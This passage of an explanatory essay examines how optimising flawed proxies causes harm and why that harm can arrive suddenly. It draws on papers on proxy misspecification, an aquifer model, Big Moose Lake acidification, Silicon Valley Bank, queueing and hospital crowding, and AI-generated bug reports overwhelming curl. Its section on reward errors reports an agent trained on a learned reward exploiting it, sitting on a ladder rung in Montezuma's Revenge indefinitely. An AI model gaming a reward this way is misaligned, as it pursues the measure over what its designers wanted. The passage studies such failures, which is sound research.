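Actual Balance holds if some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds and the optimiser settles into a final state, people end up worse off than they started. The recommender example meets this condition. With no diversity at all, welfare is highest when the other three attributes are at 5.77 each, which gives a total of 17.3, below the starting level of 17.6.

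I think Actual Balance is the better basis for expecting eventual harm. It allows welfare to have a floor, and it requires only that completely losing something unmeasured would leave people worse off than they are now. That is often plausible, for example if a school taught nothing outside the test.

Actual Balance uses only the ranking of states. Neth counts this as a strength, since people can accept the condition without believing in exact amounts of welfare. But it also means that the condition can't distinguish a slight decline from a collapse, because a welfare function that falls slightly and one that falls steeply can rank every state in the same order. To describe the size of the loss, Neth defines two further quantities, which do need exact amounts. One compares the final state with the best feasible state, and the other compares it with the starting point. In the recommender example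 they are 5.9 and 3.4 points. Neither quantity involves time, so they don't measure how suddenly welfare falls.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

The proxies discussed so far omit an attribute. Neth notes that a proxy could instead include every attribute but weight them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. If the range of feasible states is bounded, then any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the maximum of some proxy that increases with every attribute. For example, a restaurant's proxy could reward both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible to people who hate them.

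Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with welfare almost everywhere. They prove that, however small the permitted disagreement, some proxy within that limit leads to the worst possible outcome under enough optimisation. The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy at the state people like least.

A spike can produce sudden harm, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that there are a million equally likely states. People value 999,999 of them at 0.9 and the remaining one, a disaster, at 0. The proxy gives the same scores, except that it scores the disaster at 1. One of the optimisers in the paper, the Boltzmann optimiser, picks each state with a probability proportional to *e^(kg)*, where *g* is the state's proxy score and *k* is the power of the optimiser. The chance of disaster is then

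*P = 1 / (1 + 999,999 × e^(−0.1k))*

The chance of disaster follows an S-curve in the power *k*, with its midpoint at about 138. It is 0.015% at a power of 50, 2% at 100 and 98.5% at 180. Anyone who tested the system at a power of 50 would almost certainly find it harmless.

The suddenness comes partly from the choice of optimiser, though. The paper's definition also covers an optimiser that goes straight to the highest-scoring state as soon as *k* exceeds zero, which causes the disaster at once. Cross and colleagues point out that they prove only that such proxies exist. The spiked proxy is not natural, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce anything like it.

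### Small errors in a reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a more natural error, in which the reward function rewards steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Its main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a large reward *M* and then returns the agent to the common state.

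The best policy is always to move. The agent then spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at the goal and the same fraction in the intermediate state, so its average reward per step is

*ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)*

With ε = 1/15 and *M* = 20, this comes to 1.12. The worst policy is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which gives an average of −1.

If the proxy rewards the intermediate state but is correct about the other two, then with the same numbers, staying in that state gives the highest proxy score once its proxy reward exceeds 1.25. An agent that maximises the proxy gets a true average reward of 1.12 when the proxy reward for that state is 1.24, but −1, the lowest average possible, when it is 1.26.

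Marklund and colleagues measure the error by how much the proxy mixes the true reward of a state with its value, which is the future reward a person can expect from being there. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. By their formulas, the switch in this example happens when value makes up about 12.6% of the mixture. With ε = 1/100 and *M* = 2,000, it happens at about 1.1%. They prove that in the three-state example, any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to the worst policy if *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

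The paper also describes how the error can arise in practice. A common way to train AI systems is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and infer a reward from their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what has happened in the clip, but they also consider where it is heading. In 2018 experiments that the paper cites, an agent trained on a learned reward played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it had to use a ladder to fetch a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

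This is the clearest case of an abrupt response in any of these models, since a tiny change in the reward takes the outcome from best to worst. But the jump appears when comparing the long-run averages of fully trained agents whose fixed rewards differ in the size of their error. For it to happen over time, something such as repeated retraining on people's choices would have to move the error slowly past the critical value, and the model doesn't include such a process.

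### What the models leave open about speed

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that eventual harm doesn't depend on welfare being able to fall without limit. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective does worse than one acting at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper makes the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about other outcomes, except within groups of equally good outcomes. It also proves that, with a suitable proxy, a limited amount of optimisation can improve on the starting point. These results establish a gain at low capability and a catastrophe at high capability, but not how steeply welfare falls in between.

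The models therefore support an expectation of eventual harm from strong optimisation of a fixed, flawed proxy better than they support any claim about when that harm will occur. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model places almost no constraint on timing. An optimiser could follow any path that meets the two conditions on *f* a thousand times more slowly, or pause for a century halfway along it, and still reach the same final state. Both theorems would still hold, whether people had decades to respond or only an afternoon.

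A model has to assume more if it is to give a rate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the proxy as the sum of the goal and a random discrepancy. They represent optimisation by keeping only the cases in which the proxy exceeds some level *m*, and then raising *m*. In one version, extreme discrepancies are far more common than extreme values of the goal, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. For large *m*, the expected value of the goal is then roughly

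*(η/m)^q*

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and *q* is higher when extreme discrepancies are rarer. If η is 1 and *q* is 2, the goal averages about 0.01 at a proxy level of 10, 0.0025 at 20 and 0.0011 at 30. Each further increase in the proxy does less harm than the one before, the reverse of what happens in the recommender example. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the proxy and there is no harm at all. Even this model gives a rate per unit of proxy, so anyone who wanted a date would also have to know how fast the proxy was rising.

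Speed matters at one point in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. They show that people can keep gaining if they change the proxy at regular intervals, but the proof assumes that the optimiser doesn't move the world too far between changes. The proof doesn't establish that a real system would stay within this limit.

The model also has no memory. Which states are feasible depends only on the resource limit, and welfare depends only on the present state. In the model, a recommender system that had neglected its community for ten years could restore well-being as quickly as it could change its settings. In real communities, goodwill may take years to build and can decline long before anyone sees a change in welfare.

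## How does a buffer hide a widening gap until it runs out?

A model with no memory can't show people using up something that took years to accumulate. To show that, the model needs a buffer.

Suppose a farm ministry judges itself by the size of the harvest, and farmers irrigate more each year to raise it. They pump the water from an aquifer, an underground store that holds *B* units when full. Rain can add up to *r* units a year. The gap, *g*, is the water farmers pump each year to meet the target, and it grows by *k* units every year. While *g* is below *r*, rain replaces everything they take. Once *g* passes *r*, the water level falls, but the crops still get all the water they need, so nobody loses anything yet.

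Let *t* be the number of years since *g* passed *r*. At that point farmers are pumping *kt* units a year more than rain replaces, so the total they have taken from the store is

*k × t² / 2*

The aquifer is empty when this total equals *B*. Solving for *t* gives the length of the quiet period:

*T = √(2B/k)*

From then on, farmers can pump only what rain supplies. They need *k × T* units a year more than that, so a shortfall of this size appears at once:

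*S = √(2Bk)*

With *B* = 100 and *k* = 2, farmers have ten quiet years and then a shortfall of 20 units a year.

| Year | Pumping above refill | Water left | Shortfall | Shortfall with no aquifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 84 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | 51 | 0 | 14 |
| 9 | 18 | 19 | 0 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The shortfall jumps from 0 to 20 even though the gap grows steadily and every missing unit of water does the same harm. Measuring the water level helps but can still mislead. By year 5, farmers have used 25 units, an average of five a year. At that pace the remaining 75 units would last another fifteen years, but they last only five because pumping keeps growing.

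A larger aquifer delays the shortfall but makes it larger when it first appears. With four times as much water, the time before the shortfall doubles to 20 years and the first shortfall doubles to 40 units. Faster growth in pumping also makes the first shortfall larger, but it arrives sooner. If pumping grew by eight units a year instead of two, the original aquifer would last five years and the first shortfall would be 40 units.

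This also means that harm can begin at different sizes of gap, because it depends on the total that farmers have taken from the store. With *k* = 2, harm begins when they pump 20 units more than rain supplies. With *k* = 0.5, it begins after twenty years, when they pump only 10 units more. Someone who knew only this year's pumping therefore couldn't say whether harm was near.

In the table, the aquifer never makes any year's shortfall worse. It prevents 100 units of shortage over the first ten years, and from year 10 onwards the last two columns are identical. But it may delay action, because people may not act until they feel a loss. Suppose they notice the first shortfall immediately but need five years to stop pumping from growing. With no aquifer, they start responding in year 0 and end up 10 units short. With the original aquifer, they start in year 10 and end up 30 short, and with the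 larger one, they start in year 20 and end up 50 short.

### Big Moose Lake

Soil can temporarily protect a lake from acid. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphuric acid in the air and falls to the ground, often in rain. Most of a lake's water reaches it through the surrounding soil, whose particles hold positively charged ions called base cations, such as calcium. As acidic water seeps through, its hydrogen ions swap places with the base cations, so the water that reaches the lake is less acidic. Weathering rock slowly supplies new base cations, but if acid uses them up faster, the store shrinks until acid passes through to the lake. Some soils also hold back the sulphate that arrives with the acid, which lengthens the delay.

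In *Changes in Valued "Capacities" of Soils and Sediments*, Stigliani (1988) describes how long lakes take to respond to acid. Lakes whose soils can neither hold much sulphate nor release many base cations respond within about twenty years, while lakes with very large capacities may show no response for centuries. Most lakes in North America and Europe take decades.

His main example is Big Moose Lake in New York's Adirondack Mountains, downwind of the coal-burning Ohio Valley. On the pH scale, lower numbers mean more acid, and each whole unit is a tenfold change. Researchers reconstructed the lake's past pH from layers of mud on its bed, which contain the remains of diatoms, microscopic algae whose species tolerate different levels of acid. The pH stayed almost constant from 1760 to 1950, then fell by more than one unit by 1980. Smallmouth bass, whitefish and longnose sucker began to disappear,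 and lake trout followed in the late 1960s.

Sulphur emissions upwind began around 1880 and peaked by about 1920, so the lake acidified fastest several decades after the peak. This can happen because a buffer keeps shrinking as long as the drain exceeds the refill, even if the drain has stopped growing. If the farmers stopped expanding in year 5, they would still be pumping 10 units a year more than the refill, and the remaining 75 units would last seven and a half years. The shortfall would appear even though pumping had not increased since year 5.

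Stigliani estimates that about 50 grams of sulphur fell on each square metre around the lake between 1880 and 1950. He assumes a constant 1.1 grams a year after 1920, which makes 33 grams by 1950, about two-thirds of the total. If the soil could absorb only 50 grams, halving the deposition in 1920 would have delayed the lake's decline from 1950 to 1980. The delay would have been longer with weathering included.

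This is a rough calculation. Stigliani has no record of the base cations in the soil over those seventy years, and uses the size of the load and the timing of the lake's response to infer that the soil ran out of capacity.

The lake's pH also fell less suddenly than it would have if the soil had neutralised all the acid until its base cations ran out. Charles, Dixit and colleagues (1991), in *Variability in diatom and chrysophyte assemblages and inferred pH*, studied three mud cores from different parts of the lake. In all three, pH fell gradually until about 1950 and faster after that. It dropped below 5.5 in 1955, 1967 or 1970, depending on the core, and they think the dates differ mainly because mud builds up faster in some places than in others. Monthly water samples, which began in 1978, had pH values between 4.60 and 4.96.

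Partly depleted soil evidently lets some acid through. In *The Story of Big Moose Lake*, Stigliani writes that a lake becomes highly vulnerable to rapid acidification when the soil has about 5% of its original buffering capacity left. The aquifer in the example reaches 5% about three months before it runs dry. If farmers began to run short of water at that point, harm would rise steeply over those months instead of jumping, but this would make little difference to anyone who needed five years to respond.

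Other lakes in the region give partial support. *The PIRLA Project* reports that pH in three Adirondack lakes began to fall between the 1930s and the 1950s, at least fifty years after the emissions began. But Stager, Wiltse and colleagues, in *A novel ecological state at Bear Pond (Adirondack Mountains, NY, USA)*, found that pH in another lake declined erratically from a high of 6.4 in the 1860s, so even neighbouring lakes do not all show a long flat stretch followed by a rapid fall.

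Harm can also build up gradually across a region because places differ in how much they can absorb. Stigliani's 1988 paper applies the same reasoning to phosphorus, a fertiliser that sticks to soil particles until the soil is saturated and then leaks into rivers and lakes, where it feeds algae. In a typical case, farmers add 50 kilograms per hectare each year and crops take up half. The soil can hold 2,000 to 4,000 kilograms per hectare, so the remaining 25 kilograms a year would fill it in 80 to 160 years. But Dutch researchers found that the capacity of five sandy soil types ranged from 3.7 to 77 kilograms per hectare for each centimetre of depth. With the same surplus and the same depth to the water table, some fields would therefore start leaking in a twentieth of the time others take, and the region's rivers would deteriorate gradually.

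The delay before damage appears also makes it harder to stop the activity that drains the buffer. Stigliani takes this point from Harvey Brooks's writing on the side effects of technology. A technology's benefits usually appear quickly and grow in proportion to its use, while the damage can come late and rise steeply. By the time the damage is visible, the technology may have powerful defenders. Coal gave the Ohio Valley industry and electricity for nearly a century before acid rain became a national concern in the 1970s.

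The aquifer model explains recovery less well, because in that model pumping less reduces the shortfall straight away. Majewski and Cumming (1999), in *Paleolimnological investigation of the effects of post-1970 reductions of acidic deposition*, examined mud collected from Big Moose Lake in 1994 and found that the lake's pH had hardly changed since 1970, although less sulphate had been falling on the region. They left the reason open. Recovery has since begun elsewhere in the Adirondacks. Stigliani's later account describes trout returning to some lakes and streams that had lost their fish. They returned after coal-fired power plants cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 81% between 1980 and 2012 and weathering rebuilt some of the soil's buffering capacity.

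A buffer can also shrink for reasons unrelated to whatever is draining it. European farmers spread lime on their fields, which keeps the soil's pH near 6 and helps the soil hold toxic metals such as cadmium. Stigliani warned that if farmers abandoned the land and stopped liming, pH could fall to about 5 in clay soils and 4 to 4.5 in sandy ones. In laboratory tests, one iron compound found in soil released half its cadmium at a pH of 5.9. Abandoned fields could therefore release cadmium that had built up over decades, even though nobody was adding more.

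### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's buffer is its capital, the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology and life-science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised from investors. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure, most of these deposits were uninsured, and the bank put them mainly into long-term securities when interest rates were exceptionally low.

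Older bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth $100 as long as new bonds also pay 1.5%. If new bonds start paying 4.5%, buyers will offer only about $76 for it. A two-year bond would sell for about $94, because its owner gets the $100 back sooner and can reinvest it at the higher rate.

Accounting rules kept much of this loss out of the bank's reported capital. As the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* explains, a bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures can record it at roughly what it paid, regardless of the bond's current market price. Here the proxy was reported capital, and the gap was the unrealised loss on these bonds. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a research note from a Japanese banking group, reports that the bank's holdings of such bonds grew from $14 billion in 2019 to $99 billion.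 By the end of 2022 they were worth over $15 billion less than their recorded value. That loss exceeded the bank's $11.8 billion of tangible common equity, which is shareholders' capital without items such as goodwill, so at market prices the buffer was already gone.

Regulators' usual measures showed little sign of this. One of them, a liquidity ratio, compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the withdrawals it should expect in a month of stress. The rule requiring this ratio did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, but the Federal Reserve later calculated that the bank's ratio would have been 102.1% in March 2022 and 102.5% at the end of February 2023, ten days before the bank failed.

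The bank's losses had built up over roughly a year when it announced, on Wednesday 8 March 2023, that it had sold about $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of about $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday. The bank, which had held about $212 billion in assets, expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed it that day, the second day of the run.

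In the aquifer model, harm begins when the buffer runs out. But Silicon Valley Bank kept operating for more than two months after its losses had exceeded its tangible equity. If depositors had kept their money there, the bank could have held its bonds to maturity and been repaid in full. It would have taken the loss over several years, earning little on its old bonds while paying more interest to keep its depositors.

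The run turned this slow loss into an immediate one, because a bank that has to pay out billions in a day must sell bonds at whatever price they fetch. Selling even some of the bonds it had promised to hold would generally have forced it to record the whole portfolio at market value. Withdrawals also gave the remaining uninsured depositors a reason to leave. The date of failure depended on when depositors lost confidence, so nobody could have calculated it from the size of the buffer and the rate of loss.

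The announcement was a trigger, meaning a shock that a system with intact buffers would survive. The $1.8 billion loss was only about 15% of the bank's tangible equity, and it probably would not have caused a run if the bank's remaining bonds had been worth what its accounts showed.

Rising rates hurt other banks too, but Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks' Unrealized Losses, Part 2* notes that securities made up 55% of its assets, more than double the share at similar banks. The bank also had hedges, contracts that gain value when rates rise, but it removed them as rates started to rise, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

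Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank reported the market value of these bonds to regulators every quarter, and he called the examiners' failure to appreciate the losses "shocking". The buffer hid the gap only from people who relied on the capital figure and did not check the bonds' market value.

### The environmentalist's paradox

Big Moose Lake and Silicon Valley Bank are well known because their buffers ran out. Cases in which people drew on a buffer for decades without harm attract less attention, so these two examples can't show how often drawing down a buffer leads to collapse.

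The natural world as a whole is a less selective test. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study published in 2005, examined 24 ecosystem services (the benefits that people get from nature) and found that 15 were declining, including fresh water, wild fish, pollination and erosion control. Yet the human development index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, had risen in every major region since the 1970s. *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox* (Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues, 2010) assessed four explanations for this, only one of which was a time lag like the one at Big Moose Lake.

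Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues rejected the explanation that people were already worse off and the human development index had missed it. Literacy, healthy life expectancy and reported happiness all tend to be higher where the index is higher, and the number of people in extreme poverty had fallen. Wars were displacing more people than in the 1940s, and reported crime had risen, but they found no credible global indicator showing that well-being as a whole had declined. They had to leave out psychological health, social solidarity and cultural change, because nobody had measured these worldwide. The index is itself a proxy, so their evidence is strong against a broad decline in health or income but much weaker against a decline in what the index omits.

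They found more support for the idea that food matters so much to well-being that gains in food production outweighed the other losses. Harvests had grown faster than the population. Across countries, they found no correlation between the human development index and forest cover or water pollution, although they caution that differences in government, health care and education could hide a correlation. The balance can differ locally. In Thailand, converting a small area of mangrove forest to shrimp farms raised the total benefit to people, but converting more lowered it, partly because mangroves protect the coast from floods and shelter young fish.

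Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues agreed that people had learned to use nature more efficiently, but rejected the stronger explanation that technology had freed people from depending on it. Since 1970, the carbon emitted for each dollar of world output had fallen by 1.3% a year, but total emissions still rose because the world economy had grown by about 3.2% a year.

The aquifer model shows why the difference between these two rates matters. Suppose farmers learn to save *m* units of water each year on top of the savings they have already made. The amount they pump then grows by *k* − *m* instead of *k*, and the quiet period becomes

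*T = √(2B/(k − m))*

With *B* = 100 and *k* = 2, increasing annual savings by 1.5 units every year doubles the quiet period to twenty years and halves the first shortfall to 10. If annual savings grow by 2 units or more every year, the aquifer never runs out. Efficiency that improves more slowly than demand grows only postpones the shortfall, but the delay can be long, and people may use it to find a substitute.

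Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues judged the evidence for a time lag mixed. Theory and models support it strongly, but the empirical support is weak and comes mainly from regional cases, such as the collapse of the Canadian cod fishery in the early 1990s. They could not say how long the lag is, how strong its effects will be or how general it is. They also described counter-evidence as hard to identify and treated this as a reason for concern. It is at least as much a weakness of the hypothesis, because rising well-being can't be evidence for or against the hypothesis if it is compatible with a lag of any length.

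Well-being would rise in the same way whether a buffer was nearly full, nearly empty or steadily replenished by new technology. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure how much of the buffer is left, how fast people are using it up and how fast it refills. The same applies to AI catastrophe scenarios in which automated industry gradually uses up resources that people need.

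## What happens when a growing load reaches a limited capacity?

Some systems fail because work arrives faster than anyone can handle it, rather than because people have used up a stock, as with an aquifer. A safety agency has only so many inspectors, and a journal's editors can read only so many papers a week. Service capacity is the most work that a person, team or institution can process in a given time. As a growing load approaches this capacity, delays increase slowly for a long while and then very fast.

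### The simplest queue

Suppose a licensing office has one clerk, who can check an average of μ applications a day, and an average of λ applications arrive each day. They arrive at random, independently of one another. The time each check takes varies at random, following an exponential distribution. The clerk takes applications in the order they arrive, and nobody withdraws one. Let *W* be the average number of days an application spends in the office, including the wait and the check.

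Since λ applications arrive each day and each stays for *W* days, the office holds λ*W* of them on average. A new application leaves once the clerk has finished those and the new one. At 1/μ days per check, this takes

*W = (λW + 1) / μ*

The half-finished application on the clerk's desk counts as a whole check here, because under an exponential distribution the time already spent on it gives no clue to how much remains. Solving for *W* gives

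*W = 1 / (μ − λ)*

The average time is one divided by the spare capacity. If the clerk can check 100 applications a day, it grows like this:

| Arrivals a day | Spare capacity | Average time in the office (days) | Applications in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |

Raising daily arrivals from 50 to 60 adds 0.005 days to the delay, while raising them from 90 to 99 adds 0.9 days, which is 180 times as much for a slightly smaller increase. If daily arrivals started at 50 and rose by one each year, applicants would notice almost no change for forty years and then see delays grow tenfold over the next nine.

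This damage function is unusual because measurements from its flat part are enough to locate its steep part. Someone who counted 50 arrivals a day and an average time of 0.02 days could calculate the capacity as 50 + 1/0.02, or 100, without seeing the office under strain. Climate economists have no such formula for losses at 6 °C.

The calculation depends on its assumptions. If every check took the same time, the average wait before a check would halve, but it would still grow without limit as arrivals approached 100. If the applications also arrived at even intervals, nobody would wait until arrivals passed 100, so a more orderly office would get less warning. Several clerks sharing one queue would also keep waits shorter, even if each clerk were just as busy.

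The formula also gives a long-run average, which a queue near capacity takes a long time to reach. The queue settles in roughly 1/(√μ − √λ)² days, which is about 4 days at 90 arrivals and 400 days at 99. When the load grows quickly, it can pass through the last few units below capacity before the queue has built up, so delays rise less steeply than in the table.

### Above capacity

Once arrivals reach 100 a day, the queue never settles and the formula no longer applies. At 105 a day, the backlog grows by an average of five applications a day. A new application waits about five days after 100 days, when the backlog is about 500, and about 50 days after 1,000 days.

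If arrivals keep growing, the backlog grows faster still. Suppose they pass 100 a day and the daily number keeps rising by 10 each year. The backlog is about 1,800 applications after one year and 7,300 after two, when a new applicant waits 73 days. If arrivals then drop to 90 a day, a level at which applications used to take a tenth of a day, the clerk can clear only ten old applications a day and needs two years to catch up. The farmers in the aquifer example could reduce their shortfall at once by pumping less, but here the backlog keeps harming applicants long after the load has fallen.

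The clerk's capacity stays the same under overload, but a living resource's carrying capacity, the largest load it can sustain indefinitely, can shrink when people exceed it.

Few real backlogs grow forever, because applicants give up or staff start to check less carefully. Suppose the clerk reads the first 100 applications each day and approves the rest unread. Suppose also that 5% of applications contain a serious mistake, and a proper check catches 90% of those.

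| Applications a day | Serious mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

An overload of 10% doubles the number of missed mistakes. Each extra application adds 0.005 missed mistakes a day below capacity and 0.05 above it. The damage function therefore bends at 100 applications a day, becoming ten times as steep. If the checks caught 99% of mistakes instead of 90%, it would become a hundred times as steep, so more careful checking makes the bend sharper. Waiting times would not reveal the problem, because the queue doesn't grow when a clerk skips the checks on the excess applications.

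### Why spare capacity looks like waste

Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, λ/μ. At 50 arrivals a day the clerk is idle half the time, and a manager whose bosses judge the office by utilisation or by cost per application will want to reduce that idle time. The manager can send the clerk more work or pay for less capacity.

Suppose an office receives 90 applications a day and can initially process 180. Each year, the manager cuts its capacity by 10 applications a day, and each cut saves the same amount of money. The proxy gap is the total spare capacity the manager has removed, so it grows steadily.

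| Year | Capacity | Utilisation | Average time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 50% | 0.011 |
| 4 | 140 | 64% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 120 | 75% | 0.033 |
| 8 | 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 9 | 90 | 100% | grows without limit |

The first eight cuts together add less than a tenth of a day of delay, but the ninth ruins the service. Each harmless cut makes the next one easier to defend. The manager's figures would look best in year 9.

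High utilisation can make sense when the work can wait. In digitising an old archive, for example, a long queue does little harm and idle staff are a waste. The pressure to fill spare capacity does most damage where work is urgent and arrives unpredictably, as in a hospital.

### Deaths on crowded wards

*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2015) tested whether patients are more likely to die once a hospital department is nearly full. Kuntz and colleagues expected rising occupancy to have little effect at first, because hospitals have several ways to cope with a surge. Planners usually aim for average occupancy of 85–90%, which leaves some beds free. Managers can then call in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder. Once these options run out, staff have to ration care even for very sick patients,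 and stress makes them more error-prone.

The data covered 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Each patient had one of six dangerous conditions: heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia, gastrointestinal bleeding or a hip replacement after a fracture. Kuntz and colleagues followed each patient for the first seven full days in hospital. For each day, they recorded whether the patient died and the highest midnight occupancy the patient's department had reached so far during the stay. They used the peak because crowding can cause a death days later.

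They then modelled the relationship between occupancy and the risk of death with two straight segments, and estimated from the data where the segments met. The best estimate was an occupancy of 92.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 96.0%. Above that point, each further percentage point of occupancy was associated with about 34 more deaths per 100,000 patient-days, against an average of 757 among patients who had experienced such crowding. Below it, the increase was 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero. A model with a single straight line gave an increase of 2.4 at every level of occupancy, which is too high for quiet departments and far too low for full ones.

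Crowding above the threshold accounted for an estimated 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, or about one in 55. Among the 17% of patients who experienced such crowding, it accounted for one death in seven.

Kuntz and colleagues call 92.5% a "safety tipping point". It is a threshold in the sense used here, because crowding doesn't cause more crowding in their model. The curve bends there rather than jumping, as it does in the table of missed mistakes.

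The evidence that crowding caused these deaths is good but not conclusive, because nobody assigned patients to full or empty wards at random. Doctors in a full department may send the healthier patients home early, leaving those who are sicker and more likely to die anyway. Kuntz and colleagues allowed for this in two different ways, and the threshold barely changed (92.5% and 92.4%). They also compared each department with itself at different times and adjusted for age, other illnesses, month and day of the week. These adjustments would not fully remove the effect of, for example, two weeks of unusually severe pneumonia, which could fill beds and kill more patients even if crowding did no harm.

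They had no daily staffing figures either, so they couldn't tell whether patients died because beds were full or because there were too few nurses. They also didn't know how many beds were usable, so they counted each department's busiest night as 100%. A manager therefore can't apply the 92.5% figure directly to the official number of beds.

Other studies have had mixed results. Kuntz and colleagues cite a study of a US hospital that found no significant effect of bed occupancy on deaths, and a study of 39 Michigan hospitals that found a higher risk for patients admitted when the hospital was busiest. A summary on Stanford Health Care's website describes a study of adverse events at four hospitals. Workload was clearly related to these events at one hospital, which ran above 100% occupancy for much of the year, but mostly not at the other three. A threshold would explain why researchers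 find an effect only in very full hospitals, but so would a weak effect that small studies often miss.

Because occupancy varies from day to day, harm can still build up gradually despite the sharp threshold, as with maize in a warming climate. Suppose a department's daily occupancy follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Occupancy exceeds 92.5% on about 2 days a year if it averages 80%, 24 days if it averages 85%, and 113 days if it averages 90%. Harm therefore begins well before the average reaches the threshold, and it increases faster as the average rises, without a sudden jump.

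Because the risk of death rises sharply once occupancy passes a threshold, moving patients from a full hospital to a quieter one can prevent deaths. If the risk rose in a straight line with occupancy, the transfers would only move the deaths. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling beds among nearby hospitals would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths, leaving aside the costs and risks of transport, and that adding 1% more capacity would have prevented 21. Staffing the extra beds only on days above the threshold would have cost 43% less than staffing them all year, because departments exceeded the threshold on only 4% of days. All these figures assume that crowding causes the deaths.

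### When people have to check what AI produces

AI can increase the load on a queue because it lets a person generate a plausible report or hypothesis in seconds, while someone else may need hours to find out whether it is right.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, had this problem with their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. They had run it in its main form since April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the bounty would end on 31 January 2026, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg had already tried several other measures. He asked reporters on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts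 the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Like the bounty on rats in Hanoi, curl's bug bounty rewarded something that people could produce without solving the problem. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that the money encouraged people to invent problems, causing "overload and abuse".

The queue formula explains why worthless reports harm people who send good ones. Suppose a team can assess 100 reports a month and receives 40 genuine ones. If 50 worthless reports also arrive, the team finishes assessing a report a tenth of a month after it arrives, on average. If 59 arrive, the average rises to a month. The number of genuine flaws is the same, but they stay open ten times as long because nobody can tell which reports are genuine without reading them.

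Curl responded by reducing the number of incoming reports, a sensible choice for a project that couldn't easily add experts. It may also have lost some useful reports. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The case is clear evidence that reviewers were overloaded, but weaker evidence that curl's users were harmed, since none of these accounts identifies a serious flaw that the team missed because of the flood of reports.

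Scientists face a similar imbalance. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT (*AI in Science*, 2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

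These percentages count scientists, not hypotheses, so they don't measure how fast the total backlog is growing. A backlog of ideas is also less dangerous than one of security reports. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year may be better off choosing from a hundred hypotheses than from twelve, provided its staff can pick out the promising ones with little effort. The unread ideas do harm only if good ones are overlooked among them, or if researchers start treating untested ideas as established.

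Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports an average saving of just under seven hours a week among scientists who reported one. Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying AI output. For someone with the average saving, that is at least about an hour and three-quarters a week. These scientists still save time overall, so their own checking is not yet overloaded, but the survey can't establish whether they check enough.

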